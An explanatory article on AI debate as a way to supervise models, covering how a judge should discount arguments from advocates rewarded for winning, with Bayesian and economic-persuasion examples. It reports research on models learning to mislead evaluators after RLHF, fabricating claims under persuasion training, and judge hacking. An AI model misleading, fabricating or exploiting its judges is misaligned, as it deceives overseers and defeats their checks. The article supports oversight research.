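# Judging AI debates: how far to discount arguments from advocates trained to win

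## What AI debate is and what it means to discount an advocate

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising an artificial intelligence system whose work the supervisor cannot check alone. Two AI models argue against each other over a question, a judge reads the exchange and decides which of them is right, and the winner earns a reward at the loser's expense. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Each debater is an advocate, meaning that it gains from the judge's agreement whether or not its answer is true. The judge therefore has to decide how much weight an argument deserves when its source profits from being believed. (Some researchers also use the word "debate" for a method in which several models discuss a problem and then vote. That method has no judge and no prize for winning, and it raises different questions.)

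### Supervising work that one cannot check

Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a program that stores uploaded files. The model returns a patch (a small change to the code) and writes that the patch is safe. The program is long, and the developer knows only parts of it.

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treats it as a shortage of time. A trainer would like to reward a model based on what hours of careful inspection would reveal, but cannot inspect every training example that closely, and so rewards some easily checked sign of success, such as whether the user seems happy. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. More time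 would solve the first problem, but it would be less help to a developer who does not understand the code.

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more frequent. The ratings reflect what the raters believe, so if raters approve code patches that look safe, training strengthens whatever makes a patch look safe. That includes actual safety, but also a confident summary and code too intricate to fault. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that where raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators' error rate on programming tasks was 31.3% before the model went through RLHF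 and 45.7% afterwards. Rewarding persuasion directly also encourages models to make things up. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models purely to shift a listener's belief, and the number of fabricated claims per conversation rose more than fourfold.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two copies of a model debate each other. Both copies see the question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a judge names the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one copy's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its probability of winning.

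A debate about the patch might run as follows. The proposer says the patch is safe. The opponent answers that line 212 copies the name of an uploaded file into a space of 255 bytes, so a longer name will overrun the space and crash the program. The proposer replies that line 180 already rejects any name of more than 255 characters. The opponent replies that an accented letter usually takes up two bytes, so a name can pass that check and still be too long. The developer can now settle the matter without understanding the rest of the program, by uploading a file whose name consists of 200 accented letters and seeing whether the program crashes.

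The debate stays short because each reply answers the point before it, and changing the subject counts as conceding. Irving and colleagues compare debate to a game of Go. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, and there are too many to write out. But a single game between two strong players gives some evidence about the move, and a novice can count the score at the end. They support the comparison with a theorem about idealised judges and advocates, and with a small experiment on images of handwritten digits.

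Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a false statement gives the opponent something to expose, so advocates do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They also concede that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds like training it to deceive. They keep the contest because the obvious alternative, rewarding both advocates when both are honest, requires a definition of honesty that nobody has. Without one, the two copies could agree on the same lie. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questions whether the claim holds where statements are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge advocates who surpass them at persuasion and deception. Both doubts would have applied to the patch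 debate if it had ended in a disagreement about good programming practice instead of a test that anyone could run.

In the 2018 proposal, the advocates choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Many later experiments assign them opposite answers instead, which forces one advocate to defend a falsehood and lets the experimenters count how often the advocate with the true answer wins. Others resemble the patch example, with a proposer who offers a solution and a critic who assesses it. Critics of this kind already exist outside debate. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to comment on model-written code. These models caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review the code, but they also reported bugs that did not exist, which is the developer's worry about line 212.

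To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one advocate argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Michael and colleagues introduced a version, meant as a worst case of RLHF, in which the consultant has an even chance of having to defend the wrong answer and the judge may ask questions before deciding. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that these odds make consultancy easy for debate to beat, so some experiments use open consultancy, where the consultant picks the answer it will defend. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person who has to decide whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. This includes a developer who has not yet added an opponent.

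All such experiments need questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge does not. Some create an information gap, typically by letting the advocates read a story and showing the judge only short quotations from it. Others rely on a capability gap, giving everyone the same material but using a weaker model as the judge.

### How much an accusation is worth

To discount an argument is to change one's belief by less than the same argument would warrant from a disinterested source. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In its odds form it reads:

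posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 patches are unsafe. Before hearing anything, the developer should put the odds that a patch is unsafe at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Suppose too that she knows how often a disinterested reviewer and an opponent rewarded for rejections would each name a plausible fault:

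| What the developer hears | Of 20 unsafe patches | Of 80 safe patches | Likelihood ratio for "unsafe" | Probability that the patch is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer names a fault | 15 | 4 | 15 | 79% |
| Opponent names a fault | 18 | 36 | 2 | 33% |
| Opponent names no fault | 2 | 44 | 0.18 | 4% |

The reviewer names a fault in 75% of unsafe patches and 5% of safe ones, a ratio of 15, which raises the odds that the patch is unsafe from 1:4 to 15:4. The opponent names a fault in 90% of unsafe patches and 45% of safe ones, a ratio of 2, which raises the odds only to 1:2. Both may say the same thing about line 212, but it is weaker evidence from the opponent, who names faults in safe patches much more often.

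### Three things a judge may be doing

A judge who lowers the ratio from 15 to 2 trusts the argument less because of who makes it. How much to lower it depends on how easily the advocate could have made an equally good case for a falsehood, and the motive to win matters only insofar as it affects that. Once the developer has uploaded the file with the accented name and seen the program crash, she has no reason to discount the crash, because even an opponent desperate to win cannot make a sound program fail that test.

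Correcting for what the advocate left out is a different task. Suppose the proposer correctly reports that the patch passed 40 tests, but a reviewer with nothing at stake would have added that it failed ten others. The judge should fully believe what the proposer said, but she also has to work out what an advocate with an incentive to win would have left out, and lower her confidence accordingly. In the human consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, 52% of the judges' errors came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. A debate gives the opponent a reason to bring up the ten failures. If an opponent that stood to gain from finding a fault names none, that is good evidence that the patch is safe, as the last row of the table shows.

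A judge may also ignore any claim she cannot check, whoever makes it. This gives every uncheckable statement a likelihood ratio of 1 and every verified one its full weight. Bowman defends a similar rule in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. His debaters must back factual claims with evidence, such as code the judge can run, and the judge stays at 50–50 until one side has made a fully satisfactory case, even if one side has plainly argued better. He accepts that many debates will then end without an answer, provided that the answers they do produce are right. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found a related pattern among model judges on code and logic problems. A critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. It made no difference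 when judges treated the objections as testimony to summarise. They tested only five pairs of models and present the finding as a hypothesis.

Dismissing an advocate entirely also leads to mistakes. Suppose the opponent attaches a file to each accusation, and the file crashes the program for 12 of the 20 unsafe patches and none of the safe ones. A developer who believes every accusation rejects 54 of the 100 patches, 36 of them wrongly, and accepts two unsafe ones, for 38 mistakes. A developer who dismisses the opponent as biased accepts every patch and makes 20 mistakes. A developer who uploads the files and rejects a patch only when the program crashes makes 8. Dismissing the opponent works better than believing every accusation, but it ignores the evidence from the crashes and from the patches the opponent doesn't accuse. Irving and colleagues warn of a similar failure, noting that debate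 is useless if the best strategy is to argue that nothing can be known for certain.

There is some evidence that listening to advocates helps judges, at least when the judges are people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges became more accurate after a debate but not after a consultancy. Results for weaker model judges ranged from clear gains to losses.

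### A verdict or a training reward

The developer may read one debate to decide about one patch, or a company may hold many debates and use the verdicts to train the models that argue in them. Irving and colleagues had the second use in mind. In their scheme, the trained model can then state its answer without a debate. Most of the early experiments, including those of Kenton and colleagues in 2024, measured verdicts on debates between models that had not been trained this way, although the theoretical guarantees cover only advocates whose training against the judge has converged. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this type in production.

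Training an advocate to win makes the judge's errors matter far more. Imagine a judge who sides with any objection that cites an official security standard, relevant or not. An untrained opponent might cite one in 1% of its debates, so the weakness can spoil at most 1% of verdicts. But the opponent wins each of those debates, and training makes winning behaviour more frequent, so it eventually cites a standard in almost every debate. The judge is no worse than before, but the weakness now decides nearly every verdict. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, observed it in models that solved mathematics problems for a fixed judge with no opponent present. The judge accepted more and more answers while accuracy on fresh problems stayed flat or fell. An opponent can help, but it can also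 learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that debate kept a weaker judge accurate for much longer, but only after they capped the length of the critiques, because the critic had been winning through wordiness.

The right discount therefore changes as training goes on. Suppose the opponent in the table learns to name a plausible fault in 19 of the 20 unsafe patches and 76 of the 80 safe ones. That is 95% of each group, so the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1, and an accusation no longer gives any information about whether a patch is unsafe. A developer who still uses the old ratio gives the accusation too much weight.

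The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences in training. Elasky and colleagues note that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed work earns a reward, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds one. This is a reason for judges to be strict, but a judge who is merely hard to persuade may teach advocates to use worse tactics. Wei and colleagues found that models fabricated more when trained against a listener who started out strongly doubtful than against a neutral one. However, those models faced no opponent, and their reward did not penalise fabrication.

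## One advocate: what economic theory says an argument is worth

In the patch example, the developer knew how often an opponent names faults in safe patches. A judge usually has no such record, so she has to work out, from what she knows about the advocate's situation, how easily it could have made the same case for a falsehood. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, using models in which a sender knows something and wants a particular decision, and a receiver makes the decision. In a consultancy, the sender is the advocate and the receiver is the judge. The models differ mainly in what the advocate can say and in what the judge knows about how it chose its words. A small change in either can mean that the judge learns nothing instead of everything.

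### One argument chosen from many

Suppose a judge tests arguments by reading them closely for errors. An argument for a true claim passes with probability 0.6, and an argument for a false claim passes with probability 0.3. (This example is invented, not taken from a published study.) If an argument drawn at random passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2. A judge who thought the claim was 50% likely to be true should now think it is 67% likely.

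Now let an advocate search through N arguments and show the judge one that passes, if it finds one. Assume that each argument passes or fails independently of the others. The advocate comes up empty only if all N fail, so the ratio becomes:

likelihood ratio of a shown argument = (1 − 0.4^N) / (1 − 0.7^N)

| Arguments searched | Chance of finding one that passes, claim true | Chance of finding one that passes, claim false | Likelihood ratio of a shown argument | Likelihood ratio of silence |
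|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 2.00 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.510 | 1.65 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 0.832 | 1.19 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.972 | 1.03 | 0.004 |

The judge may read exactly the same words in every row. But an advocate with ten arguments to choose from can find a passing one for 97% of false claims, so finding one is very weak evidence that the claim is true. The advocate's silence is strong evidence against the claim, cutting the odds that it is true by a factor of about 16 even after only five failed attempts.

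A judge can make large errors if she misjudges how many arguments the advocate tried. If she thinks she is seeing a random argument, but the advocate picked it from ten, she moves from 50% to 67% when she should move to 51%. The opposite mistake leads to a larger error when the advocate has nothing to show. If she believes it tried ten arguments and it tried only one, she gives the claim a 0.4% chance of being true when she should give it 36%.

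Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the advocate tried one argument or ten. The ratio for a shown argument is then 1.26, well below the midpoint between 2 and 1.03, because an advocate with an argument to show is more likely to have tried ten. The ratio for silence is 0.55, almost the same as for a single attempt, because an advocate with nothing to show probably tried only one. Moderate doubt about how many arguments the advocate tried therefore removes most of the information in its silence.

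The result also depends on the arguments being independent. If all ten rest on the same premise, they all succeed or fail together, and the ratio stays at 2 however many the advocate tries. Real arguments fall somewhere between these two cases. Long searches are easy for a language model, though. Researchers often have a model write N candidate arguments and use the one that a scoring model rates most persuasive, a method called best-of-N.

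### When silence gives the answer away

In the table, silence is informative because the judge knows the advocate would have spoken if it could. The oldest results in this field extend that reasoning. As Titova and Zhang (2025) recount in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, the economists Grossman and Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that an advocate who can withhold facts but cannot lie may end up revealing everything.

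To see how, suppose a patch has passed some number of tests from 0 to 10, with each number equally likely. The proposer knows the number and can either prove it or say nothing. Its reward is the number the developer expects. If every proposer stayed silent, the developer would expect 5, so a proposer whose patch passed 6 or more would do better to prove it. Once those proposers speak, the silent ones have numbers from 0 to 5, and the developer expects 2.5 from them. Now the proposers with 3, 4 or 5 prefer to speak. That leaves 0 to 2, with an average of 1, so the proposer with 2 speaks, and then the proposer with 1. Only a proposer whose patch failed every test has no reason to speak. Economists call this unravelling.

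The judge learns the whole truth here, even though the advocate would rather hide it, because she believes every statement in full and assumes the worst about any omission. But this works only under strict conditions: the proposer must be unable to lie, and the developer must know that the proposer has the test results and wants a high number. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) lists several ways unravelling can fail: evidence may be costly to disclose, the direction of the advocate's bias may depend on what it knows, or the judge may be unsure how much evidence the advocate has. If the proposer may never have run the tests, its silence may be innocent.

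Scepticism can survive some forms of secrecy. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) considers a sender who chooses what to find out without the receiver seeing the choice. It proves that if the sender can prove some news better than the receiver's starting belief, then in any equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing its own part alone) the receiver is as sceptical as possible. She treats every message as coming from the sender with the least favourable information that could have sent it.

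The argument fails more completely when the verdict is yes or no. Titova and Zhang point out that a seller whose product is good enough to buy gains nothing by proving that it is better still, so he may as well make a vague statement that also fits some worse products. Likewise, suppose the developer accepts any patch that she expects to have passed at least 5 tests. If all the proposers stay silent, she expects each patch to have passed 5 and accepts them all, including the one that failed every test, so no proposer has a reason to speak.

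Silence also needs to have a single worst meaning. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) describes an incumbent politician who knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit a voter better, and can either prove it or say nothing. The voter receives 1 for electing the better challenger, 0 for electing the worse one and 0.9 for keeping the incumbent. In one equilibrium she learns which challenger is better, because she would take silence as a sign that it is, say, the left-wing one, and vote the incumbent out anyway. But the incumbent has the same reason to stay silent in both cases, so silence should leave her at 50–50, and she then does best to keep the incumbent. The paper proposes a test that rejects an equilibrium if some group of senders could all gain by announcing a different plan that the receiver then interprets correctly. In this example, the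 only equilibrium that passes is the one in which the incumbent stays silent in both cases.

### Talk that anyone could produce

Unravelling requires that the advocate cannot make false statements. Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk drops this requirement. Economists call talk cheap if making a statement brings no expense or penalty in itself and the advocate can say the same things whatever the truth is.

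In the standard version of the model, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The judge wants her estimate to match it, while the advocate wants her estimate to be too high by some amount b. The advocate cannot credibly name the exact number, because if the judge believed it, it would add b. It can credibly say something vaguer. Suppose it says "low" for numbers below some boundary a and "high" for numbers above. The judge then estimates a/2 or (1 + a)/2. An advocate exactly at the boundary must have no preference between the two words, so the estimate it wants, a + b, must lie halfway between the judge's two estimates:

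a + b = (2a + 1)/4, which gives a = 1/2 − 2b

With b = 0.1, "low" covers the numbers from 0 to 0.3 and "high" covers the rest. When b reaches 0.25, the boundary falls to 0 and the judge can learn nothing from what the advocate says.

An advocate rewarded only for winning is a more extreme case than one that shades the truth by a fixed amount, because it argues for the same verdict whatever the facts are. If an uncheckable sentence made the judge more likely to agree, every such advocate would use it, whether its case was true or false, so the sentence would have a likelihood ratio of 1. This supports the earlier rule of ignoring whatever one cannot check, at least when the source is rewarded only for winning.

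The case for the rule weakens as the advocate's and the listener's interests converge. *The Limits of Verifiability* studies a sender who knows more than her evidence can prove. Tying her claims to the evidence makes her more credible but prevents her from passing on what she knows and can't prove. Verifiability helps communication when her interests differ enough from the listener's. When their interests are closely aligned, a requirement to disclose all the evidence is neither stable nor efficient. A developer could therefore reasonably listen to a disinterested reviewer's hunch that something is wrong with a patch, while ignoring the same hunch from an opponent that is rewarded for rejections.

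### An investigation designed to convict

An advocate may also influence the judge by deciding what evidence will exist. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad. Both the judge and the prosecutor know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the experts. The law then requires him to report the result in full.

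With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because innocence is more likely. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better by choosing an imperfect investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant then has a 50% chance of being guilty, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she settles ties in the prosecutor's favour, so she convicts. A slightly more informative investigation would remove the tie and only slightly reduce the number of convictions. The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

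The judge reasons correctly and knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation. The incriminating result has a likelihood ratio of 1/(3/7), or about 2.3, and she gives it exactly that weight, which is just enough to turn odds of 3 to 7 into even odds. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs average out to the 30% she started with. They do, because she ends at 50% in 60% of cases and at 0% in the other 40%. The prosecutor designs the investigation so that whenever she convicts, the evidence is only just strong enough. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this holds generally for such investigations. When the judge takes the decision that the sender (here, the prosecutor) likes least, she is certain that it is correct. Otherwise, unless she is already certain of the facts, she is effectively indifferent between two decisions.

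The judge makes as many mistakes with the prosecutor's investigation as without one. If she acquits everyone without an investigation, she acquits 30 guilty people per 100 defendants. If she follows the prosecutor's investigation, she convicts 30 innocent people instead. Discounting correctly keeps her from doing worse than if she had ignored the prosecutor, but it doesn't help her do better.

A stricter standard of proof would help her. If she committed in advance to convict only when she is at least 90% sure, then by the same arithmetic the prosecutor's best investigation would incriminate the 30 guilty defendants and about 3 innocent ones. Her mistakes would fall from 30 to about 3. She has to commit in advance because once she sees a result that makes guilt 60% likely, she would rather convict. This supports a strict standard like Bowman's, although he proposed his for debates, not for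 a single advocate.

The prosecutor's power depends on Kamenica and Gentzkow's explicit assumption that he cannot distort or conceal the result once he knows it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this assumption. In its example, a central bank issues an official report by an announced method, but with some probability a political leader secretly dictates the message instead, and the firm reading the report cannot tell which has happened. In the prosecutor's case, if he can secretly replace the result less than three-sevenths of the time (about 43%), he can still obtain convictions in 60% of cases, though he has to choose a more accurate official investigation to make up for the tampering. If he can replace it more often than that, an incriminating report is never convincing enough and the judge acquits everyone, so a slight increase in an advocate's freedom to cheat can eliminate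 its influence.

### True statements without a promise

An advocate in a consultancy usually looks at the facts and then decides what to say, without first committing to how it will investigate. Titova and Zhang analyse this situation, assuming that the advocate's statements must be true but may be vague. Each statement is a list of possible states of the world that must include the true one. The judge then picks from a limited set of decisions.

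With this change, the judge in the prosecutor's case convicts the 30 guilty defendants and nobody else. A prosecutor with a guilty defendant can prove guilt, so he always obtains a conviction. A prosecutor with an innocent defendant can only say "innocent" or "innocent or guilty". He cannot get just three in seven innocent defendants convicted with the vague statement, because if it worked he would use it every time, and then it would no longer persuade the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor won more convictions because he committed himself before seeing the result.

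But this result depends on there being only two possible states. Titova and Zhang prove that when the judge has two choices and the possible states vary continuously, the advocate can do as well without a promise as with one. When there are finitely many states, each with a small probability, the advocate can come close. For example, there might be 100 equally likely case files, 30 of them about guilty people. In all 30 of those files and in 30 of the innocent ones, the defendant's phone was within a mile of the crime. The prosecutor never lies, and says this whenever it is true. The judge correctly infers a 50% chance of guilt and convicts all 60 defendants, including the 30 who are innocent. The other 40 go free because the prosecutor cannot truthfully say this about them.

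Two conditions make such a pattern stable. In every state, the prosecutor must do at least as well as he would by proving the state outright, and the judge, knowing which files the statement covers, must find it worthwhile to convict. A more suspicious judge can upset the pattern by treating the phone evidence as a sign of innocence unless the prosecutor also identifies the file. He then has to prove guilt case by case, and she makes no mistakes. Both patterns are equilibria of the same game, so the result depends on how the judge interprets vague statements.

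Applied to the same 100 defendants, the models give these results:

| What the prosecutor can do | Defendants the judge convicts | Judge's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Make only uncheckable claims | 0 | 30 |
| Fix an investigation in advance and report the result in full | 60 | 30 |
| Withhold facts but not lie, with only guilt or innocence to reveal | 30 | 0 |
| Withhold facts but not lie, with 100 distinguishable cases | 30 to 60 | 0 to 30 |

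The judge discounts correctly in every row, and the prosecutor's motive is always the same. How many mistakes she makes depends on what he can say and prove. Machine-learning researchers have begun to run such games with language models as players. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), for example, models play both sender and receiver in courtroom scenes.

### Why a well-supplied advocate meets more scepticism

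Both likelihood ratios in the first table fall as the advocate searches more arguments. Whether the judge hears an argument or nothing, she should find the claim less likely if the advocate had ten arguments to choose from than if he had two. Rappoport proves a general result of this kind for advocates who can withhold evidence but not invent it.

He starts from a definition of having more evidence. One collection of evidence can imitate another if the advocate can turn the first into the second by leaving things out. A prosecutor with DNA results and a witness can pass for one with only a witness, but not the reverse. Let f and g be two beliefs that a judge might hold about the advocate's collection. Belief f credits the advocate with more evidence than g if, whenever a collection t can imitate a collection t′,

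f(t) × g(t′) ≥ f(t′) × g(t)

In words, f makes the collection with more to hide relatively more likely. Rappoport shows that if the judge holds f instead of g, the advocate gets a less favourable decision whatever evidence it really has and whatever the judge's preferences. Conversely, when f and g allow for the same collections, if one belief is worse for the advocate whatever its evidence and the judge's preferences, that belief must be the one that credits it with more evidence. Where a game has several equilibria, the result applies to the one that is best for the judge.

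A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. A prosecutor may or may not have found a witness. If the witness saw the defendant at the scene, guilt is 90% likely. If the witness was there and did not see the defendant, guilt is 10% likely. Without a witness, it is 50% likely. Suppose half of all witnesses saw the defendant, and the prosecutor presents a witness who did but conceals one who did not. If he presents nobody, jurors should draw different conclusions depending on how likely they think he was to find a witness. A juror who thinks he had a 20% chance should put the probability of guilt at 46%, and one who thinks he had an 80% chance should put it at 23%.

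Rappoport connects this to what criminologists call the CSI effect. Shelton, Kim and Barak reported in 2009 that jurors who knew more about forensic science were less likely to convict on the same evidence. On Rappoport's account, these jurors expect prosecutors to have more evidence available and wonder why they have not seen it.

His result also shows that a judge who raises her estimate of the number of pieces of evidence does not always become more sceptical. Scepticism is sure to rise only if each larger number becomes more likely relative to each smaller one, and it is not enough for larger numbers to become more likely overall. If this condition fails, judges with some preferences will treat the advocate better in at least one case.

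An advocate therefore benefits if the judge thinks it has little evidence, however much it really has. Rappoport considers a sender who may be strategic or may be honest, always disclosing everything. A strategic sender does better when the judge thinks it is more likely to be honest, because she is less inclined to suspect that missing evidence has been concealed. An advocate trained to win thus also gains from being mistaken for a disinterested source. The developer therefore has reason to find out how many attempts a model made before it produced its summary of a patch, as well as what the summary says.

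The judge may also benefit from asking for evidence early. Rappoport considers an entrepreneur who gathers evidence gradually and an investor who can ask for disclosures before the evidence is complete. Some investors gain from asking early because the entrepreneur doesn't yet know what he will later want to hide. But the investor may as well wait if every piece of evidence reveals the sequence of investigations that produced it. For example, a prototype's performance results also prove that the company built the prototype first.

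### Whether a checked argument stands whoever makes it

Against all this, one can hold that a judge should examine the argument and forget the speaker. The probabilistic version of this view runs as follows. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and informed people come to believe the claim because of those arguments. A judge who knows only that an expert believes the claim can infer that there are probably good arguments for it. But once she has the arguments herself and can follow every step, the expert's opinion tells her little or nothing more. In the language of probability, the argument screens off its source:

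P(claim is true | argument and source) = P(claim is true | argument)

The view is correct if the judge can check every step and has all the relevant arguments. The first table shows what happens when she has only one. Suppose an advocate with five arguments picks at random among those that pass and shows her the third. That the third argument passes has a likelihood ratio of 2, whoever reports it. The advocate's choice to show it is further evidence, with a ratio of 0.595, because the third argument is more likely to have been the only one available if the claim is false. Multiplying the two ratios gives the 1.19 in the table. A judge who can examine the other four arguments herself can drop the second ratio and ignore the advocate. Otherwise she has to include it, even though she has found no fault in the argument she read.

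Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes the position of a judge who hears only one side. A clever arguer is trying to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to say anything false, but he can leave facts out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are in fact more likely to have one. Yudkowsky asks whether the buyer must raise her estimate of the chance that the box holds a diamond each time she hears such a fact. If so, an arguer with enough facts to choose from could make her believe anything.

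In the discussion below the essay, Yudkowsky explains that the judge's belief should rise with each new point, since it rules out the possibility that the arguer had no more, and drop sharply when he says "Therefore", since that rules out further points. Suppose the judge from the first table knows that the arguer has looked at ten arguments and will present every one that passes, one at a time. She starts at 50% and should rise to 51% after the first argument, 54% after the second and 62% after the third. If he then stops, she should fall to 14%, because she would expect about three of the ten to pass if the claim were false and about six if it were true. If a power cut had ended the conversation after the third argument, she should have stayed at 62%.

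So an advocate can present three sound arguments for a claim and leave a rational judge more doubtful of it than before. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* offers this as a possible explanation for the backfire effect, in which people shown evidence against their beliefs come to hold them more firmly. If they assume they are seeing the best available evidence, and it is weak, they have some reason to conclude that no stronger evidence exists.

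The conclusion alone is worth even less. *The Bottom Line* compares a curious inquirer, who examines the boxes and then writes down an estimate, with an arguer who writes his conclusion first. The inquirer's estimate depends on how the boxes look, while the arguer's conclusion depends only on which owner paid him more. His arguments can still carry information because some false claims are hard to argue for, and that difficulty accounts for the difference between 0.6 and 0.3 in the example.

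A judge whose test can't separate true claims from false ones faces a worse problem. In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalls reading unorthodox histories of the ancient world and then their critics, and finding each side completely convincing until he read the next. He concluded that his being convinced by an argument in this field was almost no evidence that it was right, and that he did better to accept what specialists believed. Arguments for true and false claims convince such a reader equally often, so even an argument drawn at random has a likelihood ratio of 1. Here the source matters more than the argument, which is the reverse of screening off. But this is a reason for the reader to distrust all arguments in that field, including those of writers with nothing to gain.

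Whether a judge can accept a checked argument without discounting it therefore depends on how often false claims pass the check and on what else the advocate could have shown. It is hard for her to know what else the advocate could have shown if she cannot list the arguments she has not seen, and every model above assumes she has some version of that list. In the unravelling argument, she knows what the proposer could have proved. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge observes the design of the investigation, and Rappoport's has a belief about every collection of evidence the advocate might hold. In a review, Kamenica (2019) says explicitly that the field deals with decision-makers who understand how the information they receive came about.

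A developer reading about a long program has no such understanding. An economist suggested applying the prosecutor model to persuasive AI in a forum post also called *Bayesian Persuasion*, and a reader replied that in most cases it would be practically impossible even to define the possible states of the world. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) extends the theory to infinite collections of evidence and discusses models in which the sender cannot prove that it has nothing more, but the receiver still needs to know what kinds of evidence are possible. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski describes a more basic mathematical problem with treating filtered evidence in a Bayesian way and connects it with logical uncertainty. A judge following a complicated argument often has this kind of uncertainty, which is about what follows from facts one already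 knows.

Without the list, she can still put a lower bound on the likelihood ratio. Let p be the chance that an argument for a true claim passes her test, and q the chance for a false one. If the advocate tried at most N arguments, its chance of finding one that passes is at most N × q for a false claim and at least p for a true one. The likelihood ratio of a shown argument is therefore at least p/(Nq), even if the arguments are not independent. With the original numbers and N = 5, this guarantees only 0.4, which is useless. But if the test is so strict that a false claim passes once in a thousand attempts, an argument picked from as many as 100 still has a ratio of at least 6. An argument that passes a test no false claim can pass, like the file that crashes the program, needs no discount however long the advocate searched.

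The guarantee depends on how well the judge estimates q for the arguments this advocate would produce. One in a thousand may be right for arguments written by people who were trying to be correct, but an advocate that knows her test can write arguments specifically to pass it. If that raises q to one in ten, the guaranteed ratio for 100 attempts falls from 6 to 0.06, and she may learn nothing from an argument that passes.

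## Opposed advocates: economic models of competition before a judge

A judge who hears only one advocate has to guess what it left out. An opponent can tell her, and often has a reason to, but whether she can stop guessing depends on what the opponent can find and prove, and on whether it gains by disclosing it.

### Two advocates and five tests

Suppose a safe patch passes each of five tests with probability 0.6, and an unsafe patch passes each with probability 0.3. The results are independent of each other once it is fixed whether the patch is safe. The proposer proves every pass and the opponent proves every failure. Between them they show the developer three passes and two failures, so the likelihood ratio for "safe" is:

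(0.6/0.3)³ × (0.4/0.7)² = 8 × 0.327 ≈ 2.6

A developer who began at 50% should move to 72%. She doesn't need to discount the results, even though both advocates wanted only to win, because she has all five and a disinterested tester would have reported the same ones.

If the judge had seen only the proposer's three passes, she would have had to guess how many tests it ran. The two failures reported by the opponent remove this doubt, provided that the opponent would have reported any others.

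The opponent also makes her verdicts more accurate. Suppose half of all patches are safe and she accepts those that look more likely safe than not. She is right 76% of the time when she sees all five results, but only 58% of the time when a single advocate shows her one pass whenever it has one.

The calculation assumes that the two advocates can find all the evidence, that the developer can verify what they tell her, and that one of them gains from revealing whatever the other would hide. If the opponent can invent failures that she cannot check, its reports are useless and she has only the results the proposer chose to show her. A weak opponent also makes her decisions less reliable. If it finds each failure only half the time, and she doesn't know how many tests there were and relies on the reported results alone, she accepts about 55% of unsafe patches, compared with 16% when the opponent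 finds every failure. If she knew there were five tests, she could avoid this by counting every unreported result as a failure, since the proposer would have reported a pass.

### What the judge no longer has to know

That last correction takes knowledge and some strategic thinking. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* when competition lets a decision-maker do without both. They assumed the parties provide verifiable information.

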